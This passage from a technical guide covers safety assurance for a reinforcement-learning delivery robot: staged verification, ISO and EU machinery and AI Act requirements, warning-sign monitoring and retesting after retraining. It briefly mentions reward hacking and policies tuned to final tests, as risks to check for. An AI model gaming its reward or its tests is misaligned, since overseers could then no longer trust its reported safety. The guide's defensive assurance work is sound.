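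Imrie and colleagues offer a procedure for collecting this evidence. Its six stages run from setting the scope and requirements through planning, training and verification to deployment. The developers record the reward and any cost function in a development log. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it while they build the system, so they can't tune the policy to the final tests.

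The procedure is sensible, but the example doesn't yet show that it produces a safe robot. The vehicle failed verification, so it never reached the deployment stage, and trials with a physical robot are future work. The formulas also swap the labels for crashing and arriving, so the formal check, as printed, requires the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of missions. This is presumably a misprint, but it shows why an independent reviewer should read the formulas as well as the results.

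### Standards and law

The relevant standard depends on who shares the space with the robot. ISO, the international standards body, is drafting common requirements for industrial and service robots. The working draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2026), defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. A delivery robot that meets visitors is therefore closer to a service robot.

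According to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*, ISO 10218:2025 is the first major revision of the industrial robot standard since 2011 and adds explicit requirements on functional safety, which is the reliability of the systems that prevent harm. It also covers collaborative robots and cybersecurity. Anyone who uses the 250-millimetre limit from the arm study in a safety case should check it against the new edition.

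ISO 13482 is the standard for service robots. In mid-2026, the final draft of a new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was awaiting approval to replace the 2014 edition. The final draft covers functional safety and physical contact between robots and people. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), sets no requirements for robots in road traffic, so a delivery robot that crosses streets would need additional rules.

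In the EU, the main dates are:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties begin for AI in products |
| By 2 August 2028 | Matching requirements for machinery must apply under the Machinery Regulation |

These dates reflect the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. Its official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moves machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply directly. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety standards body KAN, says this change was long contentious.

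The duties still remain. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, technical documentation, human oversight, robustness, logging, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until it does, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains, the regulation's general health and safety requirements apply in full, although no harmonised standards for AI in machinery exist yet.

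The legal requirements for a learned function depend heavily on whether it counts as a safety component. The AI Act's new definition includes any component that exists to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and any component whose failure endangers them. A policy that steers a heavy robot past people could fall under the second part even if its purpose is to deliver parcels.

The Machinery Regulation also requires an outside body to assess some learned components. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, describes them as safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It is unclear whether this includes a policy that stopped learning before sale. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that it does, because the behaviour evolved during training. That is one firm's interpretation,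 so a manufacturer should settle the question with an assessment body before finalising the design. The assessment would probably be simpler if a conventional scanner and brake performed the safety function and the learned policy handled only navigation.

### Monitor the robot and retest after changes

Conditions will change after release, even if the policy doesn't. A new shelf in the aisle may hide people from the scanner, or worn wheels may lengthen the braking distance. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez recommend recording the state, action and reward at every step so that engineers can trace the causes of a failure. These records may also show where the reward doesn't match the outcomes. Imrie and colleagues also log erroneous behaviour, including the sequence of events before each failure, because a contact may result from a decision made several seconds earlier.

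Bragg and Habli distinguish lagging indicators, such as past accidents, from warning signs that appear before an accident. For the delivery robot, warning signs include emergency stops, interventions by the action filter, close passes at speed and sensor readings outside the training range.

Warning signs are useful because they are more common than contacts. Suppose the fleet makes 5,000 trips a day, its independent stop triggers about once a day and its contact rate is at the limit. If both rates double, the stops in a 30-day month rise from about 30 to about 60, which is hard to miss. Contacts rise from an average of 1.5 to 3, which could easily be chance. The team should agree in advance how many stops will lead it to slow the fleet down and how many will lead it to take the fleet out of service.

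After retraining, the old network's clean trips no longer count as direct evidence. How much the team has to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Reward, cost or training algorithm | Checks on paper, reward-hacking checks and all six stages |
| Policy retrained with the same reward | Reward-hacking checks and all six stages |
| Input statistics, sensor or control rate | All six stages, even if the network is the same |
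| Action filter or independent stop | Fault injection and braking tests, then stages 4 to 6 |
| New building or different group of people | Scenario frequencies, targeted trials and stages 5 and 6 |

An independent stop reduces the testing needed for each update. If the stop and the conditions around it haven't changed, its 300 successful tests remain valid, and the new policy needs 3,000 supervised trips instead of 300,000. Five robots could complete these in 12 days while the rest of the fleet keeps the old version. Before these trips, the new policy can run in shadow mode, in which it calculates commands from live sensor data while the old policy drives. This shows where the two policies' commands differ, but not how people would react to the new policy.

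Updates can have legal consequences as well. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the Machinery Regulation defines "substantial modification" and will require those who modify machinery to assess the risk. The AI Act exempts some high-risk systems placed on the market before its duties begin, but a significant change to the design ends the exemption. The provisions that the Commission must copy into the machinery rules don't include this exemption, so a manufacturer shouldn't count on it. A manufacturer that keeps the frozen version together with its reward and test results can show what an update changed, and can restore the old version if the warning signs increase.
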